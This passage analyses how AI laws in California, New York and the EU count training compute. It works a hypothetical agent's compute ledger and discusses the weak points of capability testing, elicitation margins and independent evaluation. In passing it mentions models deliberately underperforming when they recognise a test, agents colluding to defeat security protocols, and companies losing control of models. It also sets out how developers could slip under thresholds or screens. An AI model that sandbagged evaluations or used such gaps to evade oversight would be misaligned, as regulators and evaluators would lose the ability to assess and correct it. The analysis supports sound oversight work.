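New York did try to cover distillation. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. In March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version that removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California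 Makeover* (2026). The amended law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model almost word for word as California does and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hunton explains that the lost clause applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model themselves and had spent more than $100 million on such training, so a start-up that distilled another company's model was exempt. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a distilled model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would have cost too little to count.

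California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), treats a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, the original developer would have stayed responsible for taking reasonable care that the modified model did not cause critical harm. The bill also made the developer responsible for copies "combined with other software", which would include a scaffold, and required the developer's safety plan to explain how its tests allowed for later modifications. These rules applied only to models whose original training took more than 10^26 operations, so an agent built on a smaller model would have been outside the bill.

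The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count more, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). For a distilled model, the total also includes the compute used for the original, larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The article is describing a lower threshold, which decides whether a model is general-purpose at all. If the same method applies at 10^25, a small student model's total could include the compute used for its teacher. But the article calls the students "variants" of the larger model, which fits a company shrinking its own model better than one training on a rival's outputs.

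The European Commission uses a different test when someone else modifies a model. Under its *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another's model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that fine-tuning by the original developer stays part of the same model.

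One third of the original training compute is a very high threshold for fine-tuning. DeepSeek greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B by distilling R1 into it, using only about 0.06% of the original compute. DeepSeek would have had to use more than 500 times as much compute to become a provider under this rule.

The Commission may still change these rules. Orrick expects the guidelines to evolve, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports new guidance on general-purpose models and a July 2026 amendment to the Act.

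### Deciding what counts as training

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give a general method for deciding which compute to include. They presume that any computation that directly changes the final model's weights counts. In unclear cases, they include a computation if it either updates those weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

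AlphaGo Zero shows why a count of training compute should include generating the training data as well as updating the weights. Choosing one move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training the network on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the weight updates would leave out more than 99% of the compute. The search counts because the games it produced depended on what the network could do at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different one. By the same reasoning, the compute a language model uses to write attempts during reinforcement learning also counts.

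Under this method, the compute a teacher model uses to generate ordinary text does not count, because other developers could reuse the text to train other models. If the teacher instead supplies its probabilities for each next token during the student's training, the compute used to run the teacher counts, but not the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act suggests otherwise for synthetic data, since one of its recitals lists generating it among the activities that count.

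They also leave out abandoned experiments and systems that send each question to one of several models, since neither changes the final weights. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, they would count only the compute of the largest one. They admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

To measure total compute, a developer would make two estimates. One uses the number of parameters and training tokens, and the other uses the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of their capacity was used. In a study of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the study recommends using their geometric mean. Developers would not have to track minor operations in detail if these together made up less than 20% of the total.

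The 20% allowance makes sense when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it also exempts most of the low-compute additions that can greatly improve an agent. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. They would let the regulator demand figures for any technique that looks risky, but the regulator would first have to know about the technique.

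### A ledger for one agent

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then trains the model on 100 billion tokens of text generated by another company's model, which has 200 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Next, it uses reinforcement learning to train the model on a trillion tokens of the model's own attempts. A customer fine-tunes the model on 500 million tokens, puts it in a scaffold and runs it as an agent for a month, using 10 billion tokens.

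The figures below use 6N operations per token for training, 2N for running a model and 8N for reinforcement learning:

| Entry | FLOP | California and New York | EU guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.6 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Teacher's own training | 2 × 10^26 | Not counted | Unclear | Not counted |
| Teacher writes the text | 4 × 10^22 | Not mentioned | Counted | Not counted |
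| Training on that text | 2.4 × 10^22 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 × 10^23 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Customer's fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^20 | Only in the customer's version | Not counted, far below a third | Counted |
| Scaffold | 0 | Nothing to count | Nothing to count | Nothing to count |
| Month of use | 8 × 10^20 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
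| **Total** | | **3.9 × 10^24** | **4.0 × 10^24, or 2.0 × 10^26 with the teacher's training** | **3.9 × 10^24** |

No rule counts the scaffold or the month of use, although they make the model an agent. But counting them would change almost nothing. If a regulator counted every entry except the teacher's own training, the total would be 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the month of use adds only 0.02%. The customer would need to do about 11,000 times more fine-tuning to reach the Commission's one-third threshold.

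The abandoned American provisions would not have covered this agent either. At 2024 prices, the compute for the model cost about $2.8 million, which is below New York's $5 million threshold. SB 1047's rules on fine-tuning and added software would not have applied to a model whose original training compute was this far below 10^26 operations.

The teacher's training is the only entry large enough to move the agent across a threshold. It is about 50 times larger than all the others combined.

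### Why an accurate total can mislead

An essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter describes three problems with compute-based policies, and all three apply to the hypothetical agent.

Some operations add much more ability than others for the same compute. OpenAI's o1, given plenty of time to reason, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. As with the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, the base model isn't known for certain, and some of the gain came from longer reasoning. But if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, the 8% of the invented agent's total compute that went into reinforcement learning may explain far more than 8% of what the agent can do.

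Developers also use a lot of compute outside the model's own training to run teacher models, generate and filter synthetic data, and train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case.

The third problem is that an agent's abilities also depend on its tools, scaffold and inference budget, none of which change the training total.

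Regulators could account for more efficient pre-training by changing the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI doubts that this will be enough, because the mix of methods is also changing and nobody has good measurements of how much each method contributes.

One of these changes, the growth in compute for reasoning training, could make the present rules work better, however, because they fail mainly when an addition uses little compute. When the essay appeared, that compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. California's total includes reinforcement learning, so it captures this growth. If the invented company did 100 times more reinforcement learning, that stage alone would take 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model above the European threshold.

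### What a longer count would change

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of "frontier model". The criteria in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

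The table shows what several proposals would do to the invented agent's total:

| Way of counting | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's present rule | 3.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Add all of the teacher's training | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Add a share of the teacher's training | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Add the longest task, at a billion tokens | 3.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
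| Add a year of use by all customers | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Count reinforcement learning ten times over | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Multiply the whole total by 5 | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Multiply the whole total by 20 | 7.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Counting all of the teacher model's training compute towards the student's total would catch small models that owe much of their ability to a large one. Leading companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones. For example, Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI. A rule limited to a company's own models would be fairly easy to apply, because the company knows how much compute it used to train both teacher and student. But it would miss models distilled from another company's.

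Covering outsiders is much harder. The student's developer usually can't calculate the compute used to generate text it bought from a closed model, because it doesn't know the model's size. The EU already has this problem, since its guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer could also get the text through an intermediary or from a public dataset. Erben and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it.

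The same training run would also appear in many totals. If ten companies each trained a student on the invented teacher's outputs, the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be counted eleven times, once for the teacher and once for each student. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If each of them had five students, the rule would cover about 400 more models, however small they were.

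Regulators could avoid the double counting by dividing the teacher's compute among its outputs. If the teacher generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the hypothetical agent's developer used a thousandth of them, and the agent's share of the teacher's compute is 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is fairer, but it leaves the agent well below both thresholds, which removes the reason for counting the teacher's compute.

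**Compute at run time.** Adding the operations used for a single task to the training total makes almost no difference, because even a billion-token task is tiny next to a training run. Regulators would need a rate for converting run-time compute into equivalent training compute. Under Ord's rule of thumb, an agent that uses 1,000 times its normal tokens performs like a model with about 126 times the training compute, which would put the invented agent at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But AISI found that extra tokens helped enormously with hacking and hardly at all with medical questions, so the same model could be above the threshold for one task and below it for another.

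Users could avoid a per-task limit by splitting the work into shorter runs. Someone who has downloaded the weights could run the model without reporting it. Some compute would also be counted twice, because the compute for reinforcement learning already includes generating attempts, and a developer may later train a new model on the deployed model's outputs. Kumar and Manning's forecast can't show how many models such a rule would catch, because it covers only training.

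Adding up all use across a deployment is easier, at least for a company that runs its own model. Counting this total would bring popular models under the law, and a widely used model can do harm in more places. However, the total mostly measures popularity. A criminal group running one copy would never get near the European threshold, but the invented model would pass it after about six weeks, even if its customers used it only for harmless tasks such as translating menus. This calculation uses the table's assumption that customers together use 50 trillion tokens a month, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

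**A multiplier for expected improvements.** Regulators could multiply every model's training compute by, say, five to allow for scaffolds and other additions that don't exist yet. This would let them act before anyone builds the agent. But it would have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25, and would be harder to explain. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, a multiplier of ten would raise the number of models above the American threshold by the end of 2028 from 81 to 165.

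Different multipliers for different methods would be a real change, and would address Epoch AI's point that some operations add more ability than others. But they would give developers a reason to relabel high-multiplier methods as low-multiplier ones, for instance by mixing reinforcement learning into pre-training. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that any definition of compute encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. The right multipliers would also be hard to find, because gains vary so much by task. If two methods fix the same mistakes, separate multipliers would count the same improvement twice.

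### Lowering the line to 10^25

On 7 December 2026, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bill's text, says it would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the figure Anthropic has recommended since June. The bill would also widen the law's coverage of model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

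A lower threshold meets California's criteria better than any way of extending the count. Developers can still calculate the total in advance, outsiders can check it as well as they can now, and no compute is counted twice. It would also cover any of Anthropic's 2026 models that took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress.

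Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that the lower threshold would cover 84 more models than the present one by the end of 2028, or roughly twice as many in total. They made the forecast before Anthropic disclosed how little compute its models take. If other developers are also using less compute, fewer models will pass either threshold, and a larger share of the important ones will fall between the two.

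AB 1 would instead use a spending threshold to limit the burden on small companies. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says that the strongest requirements, including state-assigned evaluators working inside the company, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Developers would also have 24 hours to report incidents like those of summer 2026, in which companies lost control of their models.

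Developers could stay under the new threshold by training slightly smaller models. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cuts it by just over half to stay below 10^25. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, the model's time horizon would be about 27% shorter (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). A better scaffold could make up for this loss. By the earlier conversion, moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro was equivalent to making its horizon about 1.5 times as long.

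The invented agent would not be covered either. Covering it would take a threshold nearer to 10^24. In the forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 doubles the number of models covered. If another tenfold cut doubled it again, a threshold of 10^24 would cover about 340 models by the end of 2028. The true number would probably be higher, because many more developers can afford a training run of that size.

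In Europe, by contrast, the pressure is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to move it to 10^26, because they thought 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would soon pass 10^25, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite calls from experts and EU governments.

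The two positions partly reflect what each law requires above its compute threshold. In the EU, every developer whose model poses systemic risk has to evaluate it and manage the risks, whatever the company's size. AB 1 would put its heaviest duties on developers that spend heavily, so California could cover more models while burdening small firms less.

Erben and colleagues also suggest letting the threshold move with the frontier, such as by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would keep the number of covered models manageable. But if the largest runs now use about 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes reports, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it. One company's very large training run would also raise the threshold for everyone, including rivals that had found ways to build equally capable models with less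 compute.

Their proposals for checking developers' figures may do more to find such models. Regulators would compare each model's test results with its declared compute and investigate any that perform unusually well for their size. They intend this to catch developers who under-report, but an honest developer whose small model had learned from a strong teacher would also stand out.

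## Can tests of the finished agent replace counting?

Testing the finished agent would avoid the problems of counting compute. If the customer's agent in the ledger can break into a simulated company network, evaluators will see it, even though the underlying model took only 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They don't need to know whether the ability came from a teacher model, a scaffold or a month of inference, and nobody has to convert one into another.

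A capability standard, such as a rule covering agents that can carry out a given attack unaided, would also keep its meaning as training methods improve, whereas a fixed compute threshold lets through stronger and stronger models. It would also fit the harms that California's legislators had in mind, which come from what a system does, and would exempt developers of large models that can't cause them.

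An agent has no single level of ability that a law could refer to. In AISI's hacking tests, the leading models managed tasks about 2 hours long with one token limit and about 14 hours long with another, so a company could truthfully report either figure.

### What a test has to fix in advance

Two evaluators will get comparable results only if they agree on the conditions before they start:

| Condition | What the evaluators decide | What can go wrong |
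|---|---|---|
| Tools | Whether the agent gets a browser, a command line or specialist software | It fails for lack of a tool that any user could add |
| Scaffold | Which one to use, and how long engineers may spend improving it | The score reflects a poor scaffold |
| Token budget | The most tokens the agent may use per attempt | The evaluators stop runs that would have succeeded |
| Attempts | How many, and whether one success is enough | An average hides what a patient attacker could do |
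| Fine-tuning | Whether evaluators may remove refusals and train the model on similar tasks | A refusal looks like an inability |
| Margin | How far below the danger level a model must score | Later improvements carry it over the line |

The number of attempts alone can change the result of a test. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time. Evaluators should use the 5% figure if a failed attempt would alert the victim, and the 64% figure if the attacker can retry unnoticed and tell which attempt worked.

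Fine-tuning matters most for models that anyone can download. If OpenAI had tested only the released version of gpt-oss-120b, which refused to answer questions about biological weapons, it would have measured the model's refusals rather than its knowledge.

European regulators have the most detailed rules on such tests. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must put at least as much skill into elicitation as the attackers they are worried about, and must test the model in the way people are likely to use it, including with the same tools and scaffolding. They must also consider how people already use similar models. The code doesn't set a standard scaffold or token budget.

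This approach keeps up with practice better than a fixed list would. But the test depends on which attacker the evaluators assume. A criminal group with a few thousand dollars would justify a very different test than a foreign intelligence service would, so two evaluators who disagree about the attacker could both follow the Code and report different results.

Companies' published tests are hard to compare for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests and results over five attempts in some of its weapons tests. An attacker with a good checker could make hundreds of attempts.

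### How large a margin?

Suppose an agent's success rate rises by ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in its token budget. Evaluators test it with one million tokens per attempt and record 35%. A user with 100 million tokens has two more tenfold increases to work with, so for that user the agent succeeds 55% of the time. The test understates its performance by 20 points. If the law put the danger level at 50%, the evaluators would have to treat 30% as the limit at their own budget. In general,

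margin = s × log₁₀(B/b)

where s is the gain for each tenfold increase, b is the budget in the test and B is the largest budget anyone is likely to use.

If the gains stop at 10 million tokens, larger budgets don't matter, and a margin of ten points is enough. If the gains continue, the margin depends on B, which nobody knows. All ten models tested on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and a run of that size cost about $10. At that price, someone with $10,000 could buy 50 billion tokens. The margin in the example would then grow to 47 points, and the limit at the test budget would fall to 3%, which almost any competent agent would exceed.

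That margin is probably too large, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and some runs go wrong in ways that more tokens won't fix. But evaluators can't tell how much too large it is without paying for the longer runs.

The evaluators will also be unsure of the slope. If they run 71 tasks once at each of two budgets, one ten times the other, and the agent succeeds about half the time, each result has a standard error of about 6 points. The difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 8.4 points, which doubles to about 17 when they extend the trend over two more tenfold increases. Their 20-point margin could easily be 3 points or 37. Using the same tasks at both budgets and repeating the runs would narrow this range, though the repeated runs would use more compute.

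Tillman distinguishes models that keep improving beyond their training budget from models that stall there. Evaluators could use a small margin for models that stall, but developers would have to disclose how many tokens per task they used in training.

The Code requires a safety margin but leaves its size to the company. The margin must allow for improvements made after the test, evaluators failing to bring out the model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards. The company must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A new scaffold that doubled the success rate could be one such condition.

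### When a test shows too little

A successful test is much stronger evidence than a failed one. An agent that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, but a failure may be due to the model, the scaffold, the token limit or a bug. In Kim and colleagues' film example, the original scaffold kept repeating one search. An evaluator who had only that scaffold would have recorded that the model couldn't answer the question.

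AISI advises treating elicitation as an experiment in its own right. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that evaluators looking for dangerous abilities need to see a model at the upper limit of what it can do, and that people have many ways to raise that limit after training. The Code gives at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most tests, and companies must pay for long runs, reruns and engineers to check the results for bugs and refusals that lower the score. Companies must also guard against a model that deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test.

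The developer may not want a high score either. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company has less reason to look for a dangerous ability if finding one brings it under the law. Their objection is strongest here, because weak elicitation is so hard to tell from a weak model. A developer can keep the score down without cheating by testing only with an ordinary scaffold and a modest token budget.

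The opposite problem arises when agents become too good for the test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite take people eight hours or more. By METR's formula with b = 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 83% of eight-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon on 91%. On 31 such tasks, the second agent would succeed on only two or three more than the first. Chance alone could produce that difference, so the test could hardly distinguish the two agents.

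A law with one danger level could still work, because once an agent clearly passes that level, it doesn't matter by how much. But the Code has companies define several measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For that they need tasks that the best agents still fail, which are expensive to make. If evaluators wanted 50 tasks of 40 hours each, and paid three people $100 an hour to do every task, measuring how long people take would alone cost $600,000.

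### European rules that already look beyond compute

The EU's AI Act has formally included a capability test from the start. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's online text of the law as amended in July 2026), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, and the Commission can designate other models that it finds equivalent.

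The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII for that decision. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. The properties that make a model a good agent come further down the list. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, mentions a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The AI Act Service Desk adds in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission designates a model that underlies agents.

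The Commission could therefore designate the invented company's model without changing the law, but it would have to designate models one at a time, and someone would have to supply the evidence. Because the standard is relative to the most advanced models, the Commission would also have trouble applying it to an agent that is dangerous but well behind the frontier.

In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's chairs explain that they drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warn that the compute threshold may soon stop working as intended. The Code's demanding rules on scaffolds, token budgets and margins apply only after a model has been classified as a systemic risk. These rules cover how a company should test such a model, but not who should look for unclassified ones.

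### When to test again

A scaffold published months after a test can make the test out of date. Companies recognized this early. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

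The two triggers covered different kinds of improvement. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, better methods alone would increase effective compute fourfold in about nine months, enough to prompt a test even if the company never enlarged its training runs. But a new scaffold doesn't change the model's training, so only the time-based trigger would prompt a test of it.

Both companies later gave up these fixed intervals. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, and in February 2026 it moved to regular reports on the risks of its models. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, evaluators set alert levels low enough that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous, even if it improves between rounds of tests. Longer gaps between rounds require lower alert levels.

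The Code lets companies define their own trigger points, and its examples include elapsed time, training compute, inference compute, the number of people with access and the tools available to the model. At these points a company may run quick automated tests, and if the results look worrying, it must assess the model more thoroughly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, gives companies wording they can adapt. Inference compute is a useful trigger because a company that raises its customers' token limit from one million to 100 million changes what its agents can do, just as it would by releasing a new model.

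Incidents can also prompt a review. The Code requires a company to reassess its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss involving its own or a similar model suggests that the risks are unacceptable. Including similar models makes sense because agents built on rival models often run in the same scaffolds. But reviewers can respond only to incidents they hear about, and California's reporting rules did not cover even the Hugging Face case.

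### Choosing which models to test

Someone still has to decide which of the many available models are worth weeks of an evaluation team's time. The obvious way to choose is by capability, which is what the tests are supposed to measure.

In practice, evaluators guess which systems to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. This helped it learn about the frontier but was poorly suited to finding a model that was trained with little compute and is unusually good at hacking.

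Testing every model is not feasible. At 20 working days per model, one team could test about 12 models a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and testing each of them once would take about 13 team-years. The rough extension of that forecast to 10^24 FLOP gives 340 models, which would take about 27 team-years. Retesting every six months would multiply the work again.

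A low compute threshold is the simplest way to limit how many models need testing, and a developer can apply it before the model exists. For duties that begin during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, regulators have little choice but to use compute or something else they can know in advance.

Cheap benchmark screens could catch some dangerous models that compute thresholds miss. As an invented example, suppose developers release 2,000 models in a year and 20 of them could power a dangerous agent. An automated test that flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones would send 117 models to full testing, 18 of them dangerous. Fully testing those 117 would take about nine team-years, compared with 160 for all 2,000, but the screen would miss two dangerous models. A screen can therefore be useful even when most of the models it flags are harmless.

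The Code already has a screen like this for models that the law covers. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model scores no higher than a model already judged safe on every relevant lightweight benchmark, and it knows of no other difference that would raise the risk. The screen's weakness is its reliance on lightweight benchmarks. Two models can do equally well on short questions but differ widely when they run for 50 million tokens, as the older and newer models in AISI's tests did. A screen for agents should therefore include at least a few long runs in a good scaffold. This would make it more expensive, but it would still cost much less than a full assessment.

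Developers who know what a screen tests might also train a model to do badly on it or, more innocently, leave out the skills it measures and let customers add them. Regulators could keep some tasks secret and change them each year, but then developers couldn't tell in advance whether their models would pass.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's company rule removes the need to choose between models, because it covers everything built by a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research. Outsiders can't run a benchmark on an unreleased model, so a company rule is the best of these options for internal agents. It is also the easiest to apply, since accountants have long measured spending.

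### Small developers and downloaded models

The same rule does not cover a capable model from a company that spends less. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, the computing for the final training run of a model like DeepSeek-V3 cost about $2.3 million, so $1 billion would pay for more than 400 such runs. Staff, experiments and failed attempts cost much more than the final run, but a developer could still build a strong agent for a small fraction of the limit.

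The ways of choosing what to test differ most in whom they reach:

| What prompts the test | A large company's small or internal model | A small developer's model | An agent someone builds from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^24 FLOP | Yes, if it took that much | Yes, if it took that much | Only the original model |
| Cheap benchmark screen | Small models on sale, but not internal ones unless the company runs the screen | Yes, once outsiders can use the model | The original model and any version that people publish |
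| Fixed schedule | Yes, if the law covers the company | Only if the law already covers the model | A retest may find the danger, but nobody can recall the weights |
| Serious incident | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the harm |
| Company spending | Yes | No | Only if a large company released the weights |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to control but the easiest to screen. A regulator can test one without anyone's permission by downloading the weights, removing the refusals, trying the best public scaffolds, and repeating the tests when a better scaffold appears. AISI, for example, did not need a legal threshold to find that GLM-5.2 stalled on long attacks.

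If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the Code gives the company several ways to respond to a bad test result, such as limiting access, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. A company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. For an open model, only the test before release can prevent the release, so its margin has to cover improvements over the model's whole useful life. If better scaffolds and other methods add five points a year, a closed model retested every six months needs an allowance of 2.5 points, while an open one that people will use for three years needs 15. The open model's developer might reasonably complain that this sets a much stricter standard for the same measured ability. The stricter standard is justified because no one can correct the mistake later, but the five points a year would be a guess, and a small developer may have no way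 to defend a better estimate.

Tests after release are still worth running. They can't undo the release, but hospitals, banks and software companies can learn from the results what attackers will soon be able to do, which gives them some time to prepare.

### California's plan for independent testing

In September 2026 California's governor ordered a review of the state's AI safety rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as part of the background AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. In November the experts recommended going well beyond the disclosure rules of SB 53. According to the Governor of California, they proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that the companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

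Testing during development and deployment would suit agents better than a single test at release. A company can use a powerful agent internally for months before selling it, so testing during training and development would cover a period that release rules miss. Testing during deployment would let evaluators try scaffolds that did not exist at release.

The plan depends on having enough good evaluators. California can build on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, reports that the experts want the state to license these organisations and revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or technical skill. They also suggest that officials, rather than the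 companies, might assign evaluators to models. METR's Rif Saurous told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, which can stop working with them.

Having the state assign evaluators would weaken that pressure and also help with elicitation, because an evaluator who doesn't depend on the developer for the next contract has less reason to stop at a convenient scaffold. But state assignment wouldn't produce more evaluators. The Code lets European companies go without an outside test if they search early and can't find anyone qualified, an exception that would hardly be necessary if qualified people were easy to hire. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits too, so they will be competing for the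 same people.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. Baseline standards can simply apply to all AI companies, but weeks of expert testing can't, because start-ups that only build on other people's models would join the queue. AB 1 would send state-assigned evaluators only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. This would concentrate scarce evaluators on the companies with the most capable internal agents and leave small developers under the lighter rules.

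The experts also want the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Lost Coast Outpost reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. Testers who found a serious problem in an agent running on a company's own servers could then get the agent stopped, but the order would not affect an agent that someone runs at home from downloaded weights.
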